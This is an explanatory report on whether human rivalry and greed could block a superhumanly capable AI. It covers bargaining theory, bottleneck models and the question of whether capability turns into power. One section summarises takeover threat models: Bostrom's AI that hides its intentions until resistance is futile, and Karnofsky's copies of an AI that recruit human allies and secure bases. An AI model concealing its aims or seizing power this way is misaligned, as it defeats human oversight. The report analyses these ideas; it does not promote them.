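# Could human conflict and self-interest stop a superhumanly capable AI from achieving its intended outcomes?

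## What the question asks and what would count as being stopped

A superhumanly capable AI, or superintelligence, is an AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including planning and persuasion. Much of the writing about such systems is about whether their goals would match human ones. Another question is whether greed and rivalry among people could keep even a system with good goals from achieving them.

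An AI's plan can be technically sound and still need the help of people who have reasons to withhold it. For example, an AI might work out how to end a disease with a cheap drug that cures each patient in one dose, and plan the trials, factories and delivery. Almost everyone would gain, but a company that sells a lifelong treatment would lose its market, and an official who had staked a career on a rival programme would be embarrassed. Another AI might find a sequence of steps by which two hostile states could disarm without either becoming vulnerable along the way. Most citizens on both sides would be safer, but arms makers would lose orders and each government would have a reason to keep a few missiles.

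The question arises in a comment on the forum LessWrong. The comment replies to *AI's goals may not match ours*, an introductory AISafety.info article about the alignment problem, or how to make an AI's goals match human intentions. The commenter imagines a superintelligence that masters all human knowledge and concludes that the teachings of Jesus are the most rational and constructive ethics available. It then tries to take money from the rich to feed and house the poor, dismantle all weapons, cut back industry to stop pollution, and abolish borders. Many people profess some version of those ideals, but the commenter still expects resistance, recalling that Jesus was crucified after telling people to turn the other cheek. The commenter thinks the outcome depends on how powerful the AI is and how violently people react.

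The commenter's point is that people's conduct reveals goals they would not admit to, so perhaps nobody should want an AI to share those goals. But the example also makes it harder to separate an AI whose aims people endorse from one whose aims they oppose, because people can endorse an aim and still object to what they would lose by it, as the drug company might. People would also resist an AI with aims that nearly everyone rejects, which it might have acquired by accident in training. In that case, most readers would hope that the resistance succeeds.

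### Capability, power and position

Capability is what a system can do when it has the means and the permission. Power is the ability to change the world as one intends, including against opposition. An AI that has designed a cure but has no way to reach a laboratory, a factory or a government minister is very capable but has hardly any power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omnipotence* makes nearly the same distinction in its discussion of God. It treats power as ability plus opportunity, so a being with every ability would not be all-powerful if circumstances kept it from using them.

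People ordinarily don't distinguish the two. Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes what he calls "powerful AI": a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. It can use the internet, order materials and direct experiments. In this report's terms, the essay describes capability and some of the means, but it doesn't give the system authority over a drug regulator or a general.

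An AI's intended outcomes are the results it is trying to bring about, whether its designers chose them or it acquired them in training. Suppose the designers wanted to eliminate a disease, but the AI learned to maximise the number of cures that hospitals report. If hospitals falsified their records to show more cures, the AI would achieve its intended outcome even if the disease remained.

How much power an AI has depends largely on its position. An AI adviser can only recommend, so people can stop it by ignoring it. If the health ministry ignores its recommendation, the drug company may not have to do anything. A delegate acts under authority that people can withdraw, so its opponents have to win over whoever is entitled to withdraw it. A ruler can impose its decisions, so its opponents can resist only through force, deception or refusing to work.

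The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar division in his book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 15*, part of an online reading guide to the book, lists his oracles, which only answer questions, along with genies, sovereigns and tools. The study guide SuperSummary describes genies as systems that execute commands and sovereigns as autonomous agents. Bostrom's terms sort AIs by the kind of work they do, whereas adviser, delegate and ruler sort them by what people can still refuse or take back. So a genie that nobody can switch off is close to a ruler, and a sovereign whose licence lapses every month is a delegate.

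### Why the question needs an AI with limits

The question is trivial if the AI is literally all-powerful. Human greed and rivalry could not stop it, because an omnipotent agent that tried to use its powers could meet no obstacle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

One possible exception bears on the disarmament case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omnipotence* reports an argument by the philosopher Alvin Plantinga about Julius Caesar, who started a civil war by leading his army across the river Rubicon. If God had made Caesar stay on his own side, Caesar would not have freely chosen to stay. His freely choosing not to cross is therefore a possible event that only Caesar could bring about. The argument rests on a contested view of freedom; Leibniz, for one, held that an omnipotent being could bring about any possible world. If Plantinga is right, an all-powerful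 AI could destroy every missile on both sides but could not make two governments freely choose peace. Whether the governments could stop the AI would then depend on whether its intended outcome was the absence of missiles or the free choice.

Any AI that people build will have limited power, so other people's powers will matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even a maximally powerful agent can be unable to do something that a less powerful agent can do. A superhumanly capable AI might be better than a health minister at everything and still lack the minister's signature, which the law requires. Opponents of equal strength would also limit it. The same article argues that two omnipotent agents could not coexist, because if one tried to move a feather while the other tried to keep it still, the result would be an absurd stalemate. Stalemates between agents with limited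 power are common, and a hostile state with its own AI might produce one.

An AI may also limit itself. Amodei lists "constraints from humans" among the factors he expects to hold back even very intelligent systems. He argues that many things can't be done without breaking laws, hurting people or disrupting society, and that an aligned AI, one whose goals match human intentions, would not want to do them. He thinks some of these constraints will loosen over time, for instance if AI helps to improve the clinical trial system. People disagree about how far capability turns into power. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) rates human and institutional limits as tighter than he does, while some people who replied to Amodei on LessWrong doubt that his limits would hold.

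An AI that people would want to succeed may be easier to stop than an equally powerful one that is indifferent to human welfare, because it restrains itself. The drug company can sue, lobby and stall, knowing that a law-abiding AI will not respond with force, while an indifferent AI would have no scruples about using it. However, the law-abiding AI should also find more willing helpers.

### Four ways of failing

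People can block an outcome, delay it, divert it for someone's benefit, or bring it about in a way that does more harm than good. In the disease case, a blocked cure never reaches patients, and a delayed one reaches them after years of lawsuits. The company might divert the cure by buying the rights and charging as much for the single dose as it used to charge for a lifetime of treatment. A government would do more harm than good if it used soldiers to force the cure on an unwilling region and the fighting killed more people than the disease would have.

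Only a block counts as failure however the AI's aim is interpreted. If the aim was to stop an epidemic before it spread, a two-year delay amounts to a block. If the aim was to end a long-standing disease, a cure that comes ten years late still achieves it, though too late for the people who died waiting. Diversion is harder to judge. If the company grows very rich but the disease still disappears on schedule, an AI whose only aim was to end the disease has lost nothing. But if the price keeps poor patients from getting the drug and the disease survives among them, the AI has failed by its own measure. A spoiled outcome is a success for an AI whose only aim was to end the disease, but a failure for designers who took it for granted that nobody should die in the process.

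Some failures have causes other than conflict or self-interest. Amodei distinguishes human constraints from several others: the speed at which cells and animals grow, experiments that often have to run in sequence, missing data, and systems too chaotic to predict. A rough test is whether the problem would remain if everyone involved wanted the outcome and told the truth. A trial in which doctors must watch patients for three years would still take that long, but a three-year delay caused by two ministries fighting over the budget would not occur.

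Ignorance is also distinct from conflict and self-interest. A patient who refuses the dose because he honestly believes it is poison is neither greedy nor anyone's rival. Amodei's human constraints are therefore broader than conflict and self-interest, since they include people's reluctance to change their habits. He says regulation or misplaced fear has reduced the benefits of nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators. In practice the causes mix, as when the patient believes the dose is poison because the drug company spread that rumour for its own benefit.

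### Six mechanisms

People can defeat a plan from which most of them would gain in at least six ways.

| Mechanism | What happens | Everyday example | In the two AI cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | Someone whose consent is necessary refuses or delays it | One flat owner will not sign for a roof repair that needs every owner's signature | A regulator's chief sits on the approval of the cure |
| Misreporting | People give false information, or change their behaviour, to get a better result for themselves | A department pads its budget request because it expects a cut | A region exaggerates its case numbers to get more doses |
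| Capture | Those who own or control the AI turn it from its stated aim to their own | A club treasurer hires a relative's firm with the members' money | The AI's owner has it design a cure that patients must keep buying |
| Sabotage | A rival damages or disables the AI, or the project building it, so that others do not gain from it | A shopkeeper slashes the tyres of a competitor's delivery van | One state attacks the data centre that runs the disarmament plan |
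| Threat | Someone commits to causing harm unless another party concedes something | A caterer threatens to walk out on the morning of the wedding unless the couple pays more | A general vows to launch missiles if inspectors enter the base |
| Racing | Competitors cut care or safety in order to build or deploy first | Two newspapers print the same story before either has checked it | Two companies release rival cures after half a trial |

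Misreporting and capture come from self-interest and don't require an enemy. The region that inflates its figures to get more doses may wish its neighbours well. Sabotage comes from conflict, because the saboteur cares about what someone else would gain, sometimes enough to give up a benefit of its own. Threats also require an opponent, although the motive may be money, as with the caterer. Racing requires competitors, but they may bear each other no ill will and may all prefer a slower pace. A veto can come from either self-interest or conflict, since the flat owner may be holding out for a payment or trying to get back at the neighbour under the leaking roof.

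How much each mechanism matters should depend on the AI's position. A veto can stop an AI adviser and often an AI delegate, but an AI ruler can override it. Misreporting can mislead even an AI ruler, at least if it can't check the reports itself. Capture may leave the AI's performance unaffected. In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei worries that a dictator or a rogue company could build and control such a system and use it to dominate the world. The AI would then do everything its owner asked but fail to achieve its stated aim. Racing can do damage before the AI even begins its task, if hurried developers build a system that pursues the wrong outcome.

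### How capable AI is in late 2026

No AI available in late 2026 meets the definition of superhumanly capable. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent ranking of AI models, with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Anthropic claims that the model coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days and wrote a working operating system from scratch, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

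Progress is nevertheless fast. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Their organisation, METR, evaluates AI models and also ran a small pilot in which researchers spent eight hours speeding up a piece of software with one of two Anthropic models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that the group using the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what the group using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Zvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites a broader METR estimate that AI research inside Anthropic now runs about 1.9 times as fast as it otherwise would, and possibly up to three times.

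These results measure capability, mostly on tasks where nobody was trying to make the AI fail. Nobody has observed a superhumanly capable AI trying to end a disease or disarm two states against other people's interests. All the evidence on whether those people could stop it is therefore indirect: philosophical argument, formal results, history, experiments with weaker AI, the record of systems in use, and the conduct of AI developers. This evidence can overstate or understate people's ability to stop such an AI, because a stronger AI might foresee resistance that defeats a weaker one, but might also give people much more to fear and fight over.

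## Arguments about whether intelligence is enough to overcome human opposition

Much of the philosophical argument is about how much extra intelligence helps when a plan depends on people who can refuse to cooperate. Amodei suggests thinking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. The idea is borrowed from economics. For example, an air force with few planes has a low marginal return to pilots, because it gains almost nothing by hiring more of them.

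Amodei rejects two extreme views. He doubts that a superhuman AI would transform the world within seconds or days, because even a very intelligent system would have to wait for hardware and experiments. He finds it equally implausible that social obstacles and missing data would leave it with almost nothing to add, because he can think of hundreds of scientific and even social problems on which a large group of very clever people would make much faster progress.

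### The limits Amodei expects

Four of Amodei's five limiting factors, including slow experiments, missing data and the laws of physics, would remain even if everybody cooperated. The fifth, constraints from humans, includes harmful social arrangements that are hard to change and an aligned AI's refusal to break laws or hurt people. He treats an AI without those scruples as one of the technology's risks, so his essay doesn't estimate how much that AI could get done.

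An AI with scruples could still find ways around some human constraints. Amodei suggests that such an AI might help create new jurisdictions where clinical trials involve less bureaucracy, or improve the science until trials on people are cheaper or less necessary. If one country's chief regulator delayed approving a cure, another country could test it.

A treatment's design can also change how many people must cooperate. Malaria is hard to eradicate partly because patients need treatment each time they catch it, and Amodei notes that a single-dose vaccine would make the logistics much simpler. A gene drive, which spreads a genetic change through a wild population, might wipe out the mosquitoes that carry a disease. That would take one or a few central actions instead of a campaign to treat millions of people. But mosquitoes cross borders, so a neighbouring government could object to the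 release, and its objection would matter more than any single patient's.

Amodei is less confident that AI can end poverty than that it can invent technologies, because corruption makes countries poorer and poverty leads to more corruption. He also doubts that AI could solve the socialist calculation problem, the question of whether a central planner could gather and process enough information to run an economy as well as a market does. Even if it could, he thinks governments would not and should not hand over their economic policy. In a footnote, he gives the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's counterargument that companies such as Walmart and Uber may be starting to understand consumers better than any decentralised process could. However, those companies can observe what their customers buy, while a planner would also need facts that people gain by hiding, such as the lowest price a supplier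 would accept (see "What game theory shows about hidden interests, broken promises and threats").

Still, health campaigns have eliminated smallpox, and several East Asian economies grew by about 10% a year in the late 20th century after their planners made a few good decisions. Amodei thinks AI could probably make such decisions better than people do now. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits of powerful AI could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years.

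Amodei sees no strong reason to expect AI to advance peace in the way he expects it to advance health, because both sides in a conflict can use it. In the disarmament case, one government's AI might get better at finding hidden missiles while its rival's got better at hiding them. He proposes that a coalition of democracies should gain a lead in AI, use it to achieve military superiority, and offer to share the benefits with countries that support the coalition. His proposal relies on one side becoming strong enough that the others prefer its terms, rather than on a clever plan to reconcile hostile states.

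The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, is more pessimistic. He recalls an engineer at a leading AI firm suggesting that AI would soon be able to provide clean drinking water to struggling cities in the developing world. Fukuyama replies that people already know what a good water system looks like, but residents don't want to pay more for water, unionised workers fear losing their jobs to automation, business owners don't want the streets dug up, and the finance minister has other priorities. In many poor countries, armed gangs also buy water where it is cheap and resell it at extortionate prices.

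Fukuyama concludes that a superintelligent machine might understand these problems but would have "no way of overcoming them". His example doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because many cities have built water systems despite unions and finance ministers. An AI might find a deal that human negotiators missed, such as pensions for workers who lose their jobs and a schedule that closes one street at a time. The gangs would be harder to satisfy, since their income depends on other people lacking cheap water, and paying them to stop could encourage others to make the same threats.

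Other writers also doubt that more intelligence would be enough. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, criticise authors who expect advanced AI to remove the faults of human institutions and leave only progress. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft chapter for the book *Computers with Salaries and Cemeteries*, complains that enthusiasts rarely explain how superhuman abilities would solve problems such as poverty or global warming. It also argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so an AI that is fluent in language may lack social skill. The second objection doesn't apply to a system that by definition outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work, but anyone who claims such a system would solve these problems still needs to explain how it would do so.

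Climate change is a good test because engineers already know many ways to cut emissions, but each country can gain by leaving the expense to the others. A better plan for sharing the cost might fail for the same reason as earlier ones. But Amodei expects AI to help make the necessary technologies much cheaper and less disruptive, which would leave many opponents with little reason to object. The AI would then succeed even if people remained just as selfish, because cooperating would cost them less.

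### When other people are the bottleneck

Suppose a cure takes 10 years to develop and deliver, with 6 years of technical work followed by 4 years of approvals and negotiation. Even if an AI did all the technical work instantly, the other 4 years would remain, so the project would go at most 2.5 times as fast. These figures are invented, and the table varies them.

| What happens | Technical work | Approvals and negotiation | Total | Speed-up |
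|---|---|---|---|---|
| People work without AI | 6 years | 4 years | 10 years | none |
| AI does the technical work 10 times as fast | 0.6 years | 4 years | 4.6 years | about 2.2-fold |
| AI does the technical work instantly | 0 | 4 years | 4 years | 2.5-fold |
| AI does the technical work instantly and halves the negotiation | 0 | 2 years | 2 years | 5-fold |
| AI does the technical work instantly, but opponents double the negotiation | 0 | 8 years | 8 years | 1.25-fold |

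The calculation applies Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much faster a system runs when they improve some of its parts. Once the AI does the technical work 10 times as fast, doing it instantly would save only another seven months, whereas halving the negotiation time would save two years. The AI would therefore do better to work on the negotiation. But opposition differs from bottlenecks such as the speed of cell division because it can grow in response to the AI's progress. For example, a company that is about to lose its market has a reason to file more lawsuits.

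The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies a more general version of this idea to research, which he divides into many tasks. If r(j) is the output of task j, the pace of progress depends on

[∫ r(j)^θ dj]^(1/θ)

where θ (theta) sets how strongly the weakest tasks hold back the rest. When θ is 1, the formula gives an ordinary average, so brilliance at one task can make up for weakness at another. When θ is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, in which low values count for more. For example, suppose that two equally important tasks each have an output of 1, and then one of them improves without limit. The ordinary average also grows without limit, but the harmonic mean never rises above 2. Jones cites estimates from hundreds of scientific and technological fields, where the median θ was about −1.

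Jones then calculates how much faster research would go if machines became infinitely good at the tasks they perform. He sets θ at −1 and assumes that a third of research spending currently goes to things other than labour. If machines improved at all their present tasks but took over none of the researchers' tasks, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. If AI could do only half of those non-labour tasks, because the rest need things like microscopes and buildings, progress would be 1.44 times as fast. If machines improved at all their present tasks and also took over a quarter of the researchers' tasks, progress could be up to 4 times as fast, and if they took over 90%, up to 225 times. Even infinitely capable machines would have to take over about half of the researchers' tasks to make progress ten times as fast.

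The 2.25 figure comes from the formula 1/(1 − s)², where s is the share of spending that goes on machines. The term is squared because a research team can move the money it saves to tasks that are still slow. Human opposition would often prevent this. For example, a laboratory that saves money on computing can hire more nurses for a trial, but it can't lawfully pay a regulator for approval.

In Jones's model, refusing to do an essential task could act as a veto when θ is zero or negative, because complete failure at that task stops progress however well the other tasks go. But the people in the model work for a wage, and none of them wants the project to fail. The model can show how much damage a refusal would do, but not how likely a refusal is or whether an AI could change the person's mind.

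Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, find a similar ceiling for the whole economy. They divide production into a physical part, P, and an intelligence part, I, and combine them to give total output, Y:

Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here τ (tau) is the weight of the physical part, P, and ρ (rho) sets how easily intelligence can replace physical work. If ρ is negative and P stays the same, output approaches a fixed limit as intelligence increases. With equal weights, a ρ of −1, and both parts starting at 1, unlimited intelligence would only double output. If ρ is positive, output has no such limit. Kording and Marinescu suggest that economists and AI experts disagree about the future largely because they make different assumptions about ρ.

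Their reasoning starts from "effectors", physical things that act on the world, such as an arm or an excavator's shovel. Intelligence makes the use of effectors less wasteful, but once they are working at their "physical and institutional limits", more intelligence adds nothing. A law that keeps the excavator off a building site would be an institutional limit. The model assumes such limits are fixed, but a superhumanly persuasive AI might convince a parliament to change the law. Whether returns to intelligence level off therefore depends partly on whether intelligence can change institutions.

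Kording and Marinescu also offer evidence that returns to intelligence diminish. Among the top 3% of earners in one study, those who earned more had slightly lower cognitive ability. Research productivity has fallen by 8 to 10% a year as the number of researchers has grown. In a 2024 American survey, the time saved by using generative AI averaged 1.4% across users and non-users.

This is weak evidence about a superhumanly capable AI. The people in the earnings study differed from each other much less than such an AI would differ from any of them. Falling research productivity may mean that ideas are getting harder to find, which would slow researchers even if nobody opposed them. The chatbots of 2024 were much less capable than the models that METR tested in 2026.

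The ceiling also depends heavily on the strength of the bottleneck, represented by ρ. According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a ρ of −0.2 implies that an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs would speed up progress in AI software about 30-fold. Epoch AI, which Forethought quotes, knew of no good estimate of ρ for AI research. A comparable number for political consent would be even harder to estimate, because ministers and companies would change their behaviour in response to the AI's actions.

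### Whether capability turns into power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a more capable AI is not necessarily more powerful. The blogger dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, thinks one diagram in the essay shows their main disagreement with people who expect superintelligence. Those people assume that capability leads to power, so they worry about losing control of capable systems. Narayanan and Kapoor don't assume this, and they look for safety in institutions, incentives and regulation.

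Their later article, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, describes a long chain of causes between an advance in capability and its effect on society. AI does good or harm when people deploy it, which gives individuals, companies and governments many chances to intervene. Many limits on an AI's power also lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. To show how persistent such limits can be, they cite air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising it have become obvious.

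In a set of slides, Narayanan gives a simpler example of the gap between capability and usefulness. An AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. A superhumanly capable AI would close this gap because it could do the rest of a lawyer's job as well, but it would still need a court's permission to represent anyone.

According to Narayanan and Kapoor's guide, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the superintelligence scenario *AI 2027*, puts much more weight than they do on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. They reply that there would still be outside obstacles to building and deploying even a self-improving system. The two sides also disagree about forecasting and persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against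 their own interests. Alexander answered that evolution never selected humans for making the best possible forecasts, so there is no reason to think they have reached the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor responded that human ability depends on tools and training as well as biology, and that teams of trained forecasters with fairly simple software can extract almost all the useful information from the available data.

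The disagreement about persuasion matters because an AI that can persuade people could gain power without force. If an AI could talk a minister into signing, needing that signature would limit it much less than needing a three-year trial. The section "Experiments with AI among people whose interests conflict" covers attempts to measure how persuasive AI is.

External limits restrain an AI that only gives advice more reliably than one that can act on someone's behalf. A company that gives an AI access to its bank account and lets it place orders has removed some of those limits itself. The guide acknowledges that its view is as much a prescription as a prediction, and says that many of the limits "are (and should be)" external. People may not follow the prescription. dkalish says that the profit motive and the AI arms race between the United States and China affect how quickly AI spreads.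 In the disease case, greed might lead one drug company to obstruct the AI while a competitor, hoping to reach the market first, gave it wide authority.

### The case that a capable AI would win

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists six "cognitive superpowers" that an AI might have: improving its own intelligence, strategising, manipulating people, hacking, technological research and producing wealth. An AI that excelled at one could use it to acquire others. For example, it could hack into computers, use them to make itself more intelligent, and then plan better. Bostrom argues that an AI might gain a decisive strategic advantage this way, which he defines as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. In his illustrative scenario, the AI hides its intentions while it prepares, and acts openly only when resistance is useless. A drug company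 that opposed the AI's plan, for example, couldn't sue to stop it because the company wouldn't know about the plan in time.

In *The Power of Intelligence* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky disputes the intuition that cleverness is no match for guns or money, pointing out that people had to invent both. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion of *Against Intelligence* says that a superintelligence with only an internet connection could today find unknown security flaws, hold millions of charming phone conversations at once, and do every remote job on earth. It could then use the money and contacts to hire people or buy equipment.

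Some LessWrong replies to Amodei make a related objection to his limiting factors. One commenter questions how anyone could be sure that most of these bottlenecks can't be bypassed, when AI would apply more intellectual labour to them than civilisation has ever devoted to any topic. Another thinks human-like robots could speed up physical experiments at least tenfold by removing the need to work through people. Robots would also make it harder for people to stop the AI by refusing to work.

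Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) argues that several hundred million hostile AIs would be a serious danger to humanity even if none of them were a genius. He argues that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run that many copies of it for about a year. If those copies worked together against humanity, they could earn money, recruit human allies, and secure a base for their computers that people could not easily attack.

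Critics have questioned nearly every step of the argument that superior intelligence would let an AI dominate humans. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a 2015 review of Bostrom's book, objected to its assumption that a large enough gain in intelligence would make an AI almost omnipotent. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the Basic AI X-Risk Case* (2022) lists objections in more detail. She argues that humans owe their success more to cooperation and accumulated knowledge than to individual intelligence, so an AI smarter than any one person may still be weaker than a society. Karnofsky's argument partly answers this, because hundreds of millions of copies could form a society of their own. But the copies would also have to cooperate with each other and avoid detection while they prepare.

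Grace also doubts that intelligence gives an overwhelming advantage in gaining power. Very intelligent people don't run the world, and Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, is not a major political force. This evidence has the same weakness as the evidence about top earners, since the difference in intelligence between Mensa's members and everyone else is small compared with the difference between people and chimpanzees.

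Her point about tools is stronger. People who oppose an AI will have software too, possibly including other AI, so the AI would have to beat a defence ministry with good tools rather than a lone official. Its success would depend on how far ahead it was and whether its opponents worked together. A government might even help the AI against a rival state, as local allies have helped outnumbered invaders in some conquests (see "Historical cases in which rivalry defeated a workable plan, or helped a stronger party").

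Grace adds that some tasks leave little room for improvement, however intelligent the player. Nobody can beat a noughts and crosses opponent who makes no mistakes. Similarly, if the least a seller will accept is more than the buyer can pay, even a superhuman mediator can't find a price that suits them both. To get a deal, it would have to change what they want, bring in someone else's money, or use force.

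Grace argues that similar reasoning would wrongly predict that corporations had already taken over, since they can do far more than any individual and their goals often differ from what is good for society. But corporations consist of people who can quit, leak documents or obey a court order, and the AI copies Karnofsky describes might do none of these things.

Grace's objections give good reasons to doubt that a small lead in intelligence would be enough, but they don't rule out domination by an AI with a very large lead. Even such an AI could achieve only some outcomes by defeating people. For example, if it conquered a country to cure its people, patients might still hide from the vaccinators.

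### An AI that accepts refusal

An AI can also overcome opposition by helping people agree. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that AI might overpower humanity, but also expects that it could provide tools for unprecedented coordination and cooperation. People can choose not to use these tools. If an AI will act only with the consent of the people involved, they can stop it by refusing, however capable it is.

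A more capable AI would still face fewer refusals. It could offer the drug company a share of the savings from the cure, or find another manufacturer. It could show the embarrassed official how to present the cure as a result of his own programme, as long as this was true. Compensation wouldn't persuade an owner who mainly wanted a competitor to fail.

Whether human opposition can stop an AI depends largely on whose consent the AI needs. If it needs everyone's, a single patent holder can block a cure by refusing to license it. An AI that only has to follow the law has more options. Many countries' patent laws allow the government to license a medicine to other manufacturers without the owner's agreement, so the AI could ask the government to do this and go ahead over the company's objections, without coercing anyone itself.

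If an AI could talk anyone into anything, requiring it to get people's consent would protect nobody. To leave people a real choice, the AI would also have to limit how it persuades them, for example by not lying to them or exploiting their fears. The stricter these limits were, the more often people would refuse.

Amodei accepts that some people will refuse AI, because he does not want to coerce them. He worries that those who most need help with their decisions may be the ones who reject it, and he hopes that better public understanding of science will reduce the problem. He also observes that most individuals eventually adopt the technologies they complain about, and that the technologies people have managed to hold back, such as nuclear power, tend to depend on collective political decisions. If the same is true of the cure, political opposition would be a bigger obstacle than a few suspicious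 patients.

### The comparison with God and free will

Plantinga's argument about Caesar and the Rubicon is part of his free-will defence, which answers the claim that evil could not exist if God were both omnipotent and wholly good. The philosopher J. L. Mackie had asked why God did not create people who always freely choose well. Plantinga replied that, since even God can't cause a free choice, it is possible that every person God could have created would do something wrong if left free. In that case, God could not create a world with free people and no wrongdoing.

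An AI would face the same limit if its intended outcome included a free choice, such as two governments choosing peace. However, the comparison is weaker for most things people would want an AI to do. Ending a disease requires patients to recover, and their free choice to take a drug is only a means to that end. An AI could sometimes make that choice unnecessary, for instance by eliminating the mosquitoes that spread the disease.

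Plantinga also counts a choice as free only if nothing outside the person determines it. Ordinary consent requires less. If a general accepts inspections because an AI has made him an excellent offer, most people would say he agreed freely, even if the AI knew beforehand that he would accept. So an AI may be able to bring about ordinary consent even if nobody can bring about free choices in Plantinga's sense.

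Plantinga's free-will defence also tries to show only that God and evil could exist together, so it is enough for him that every free person might do wrong. But to predict that an AI would fail, one would have to show that the people whose help it needed, such as generals, would probably refuse its offers, not just that they might.

In Plantinga's free will defense, God could override people's choices but has a reason to value their freedom. An AI might have no such reason, and might not be strong enough to override anyone. If a general refuses to give up his missiles, an AI that respects consent won't take them, while a more ruthless one might try and fail because his soldiers are guarding the base.

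## What game theory shows about hidden interests, broken promises and threats

A general who refuses to give up his missiles might still prefer a world in which both sides had disarmed. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, helps explain why people miss deals that would benefit them all. In most of its models, people reason perfectly, so when such a model predicts that a deal will fail, making everyone cleverer would not be enough to save the deal.

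### Bargaining when each side hides its price

Suppose a drug company owns a patent that a health ministry needs for a cure. Only the company knows the lowest price it would accept, and only the ministry knows the highest price it would pay. Each price is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $1 billion, and the two prices are independent. A sale is worthwhile whenever the ministry's price is higher, which happens half the time. The gap in those cases averages about $333 million, so the average gain over all cases is about $167 million.

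In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that no voluntary arrangement can secure all of this gain without outside money. They assume that the two figures are independent, that their possible ranges overlap, and that every figure within each range is possible. They also assume that both sides are risk-neutral (each cares only about its average payoff) and that either can walk away if it expects to lose.

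The deal can fail because each side can gain by misreporting its figure. For example, suppose both sides name a price at the same time, and the patent is sold at the midpoint if the ministry's price is higher. The company's best strategy is to ask for two-thirds of its true figure plus $250 million, and the ministry's is to offer two-thirds of its true figure plus about $83 million. If the true figures are $400 million and $600 million, the company asks for about $517 million and the ministry offers about $483 million. The sale falls through, although it would have created $200 million of value.

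Under these strategies, a sale happens only if the true figures differ by at least 1/4. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no voluntary, unsubsidised arrangement has a higher average gain in this example. If d is the gap between the figures, the average gain is

∫ d(1 − d) dd, from d = 1/4 to d = 1, which equals 9/64

or about $141 million. The two sides miss 44% of the worthwhile sales but lose only 16% of the gain, because the sales they miss are the least valuable ones.

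| How the two sides deal | When a sale happens | Average gain | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mediator knows both figures | Whenever the ministry's figure is higher | $167 million | 100% |
| Best voluntary arrangement without a subsidy | When the gap is at least $250 million | $141 million | 84% |
| Fixed price of $500 million | When both sides accept that price | $125 million | 75% |
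| A broker maximises its own profit | When the gap is at least $500 million | $83 million | 50% |

The fixed price requires no intelligence and secures three-quarters of the gain. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) showed that a well-chosen fixed price secures at least half of the full gain if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. A profit-seeking broker does worse than the fixed price in this example, and it also keeps half of the $83 million. An AI mediator that worked for its owner's profit could therefore do more damage than the hidden prices did.

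A superhumanly capable mediator would face the same 84% limit if it knew only what the two sides told it. Whatever the rules of the bargaining, a mediator could ask each side for its true figure in confidence, work out how that side would have bargained, and carry out the result. Anyone who gained by lying to this mediator would also have gained by bargaining differently under the original rules. It is therefore enough to check arrangements in which honesty is each side's best policy, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's proof covers all of those. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) similarly concludes that such failures come from people's incentives rather than a lack of capability, so general advances in AI may not solve them by default.

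### How an AI could get around hidden prices

An AI with enough money could do better by subsidizing the sale so that neither side gains by lying. Suppose the ministry pays the lowest price the company reports it would accept, and the company receives the highest price the ministry reports it would pay. Neither side can improve its own price by lying, because its report affects only whether the sale happens. But each side then receives the whole gain from the sale, so the AI has to add a subsidy equal to that gain, which averages 1/6. This is the smallest subsidy that works. It could still be worthwhile for an AI that wanted to end the disease, since patients' lives may be worth far more than the ministry's budget allows it to pay.

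The AI would also need no subsidy if it could make both sides take part. Myerson and Satterthwaite cite an arrangement by the economists Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet that secures the full gain this way. But someone who already knows their own figure may expect to lose by joining. An AI ruler could force such a person to take part, but an adviser could not. A delegate might persuade both sides to sign up before they learned their figures, when each could still expect to gain.

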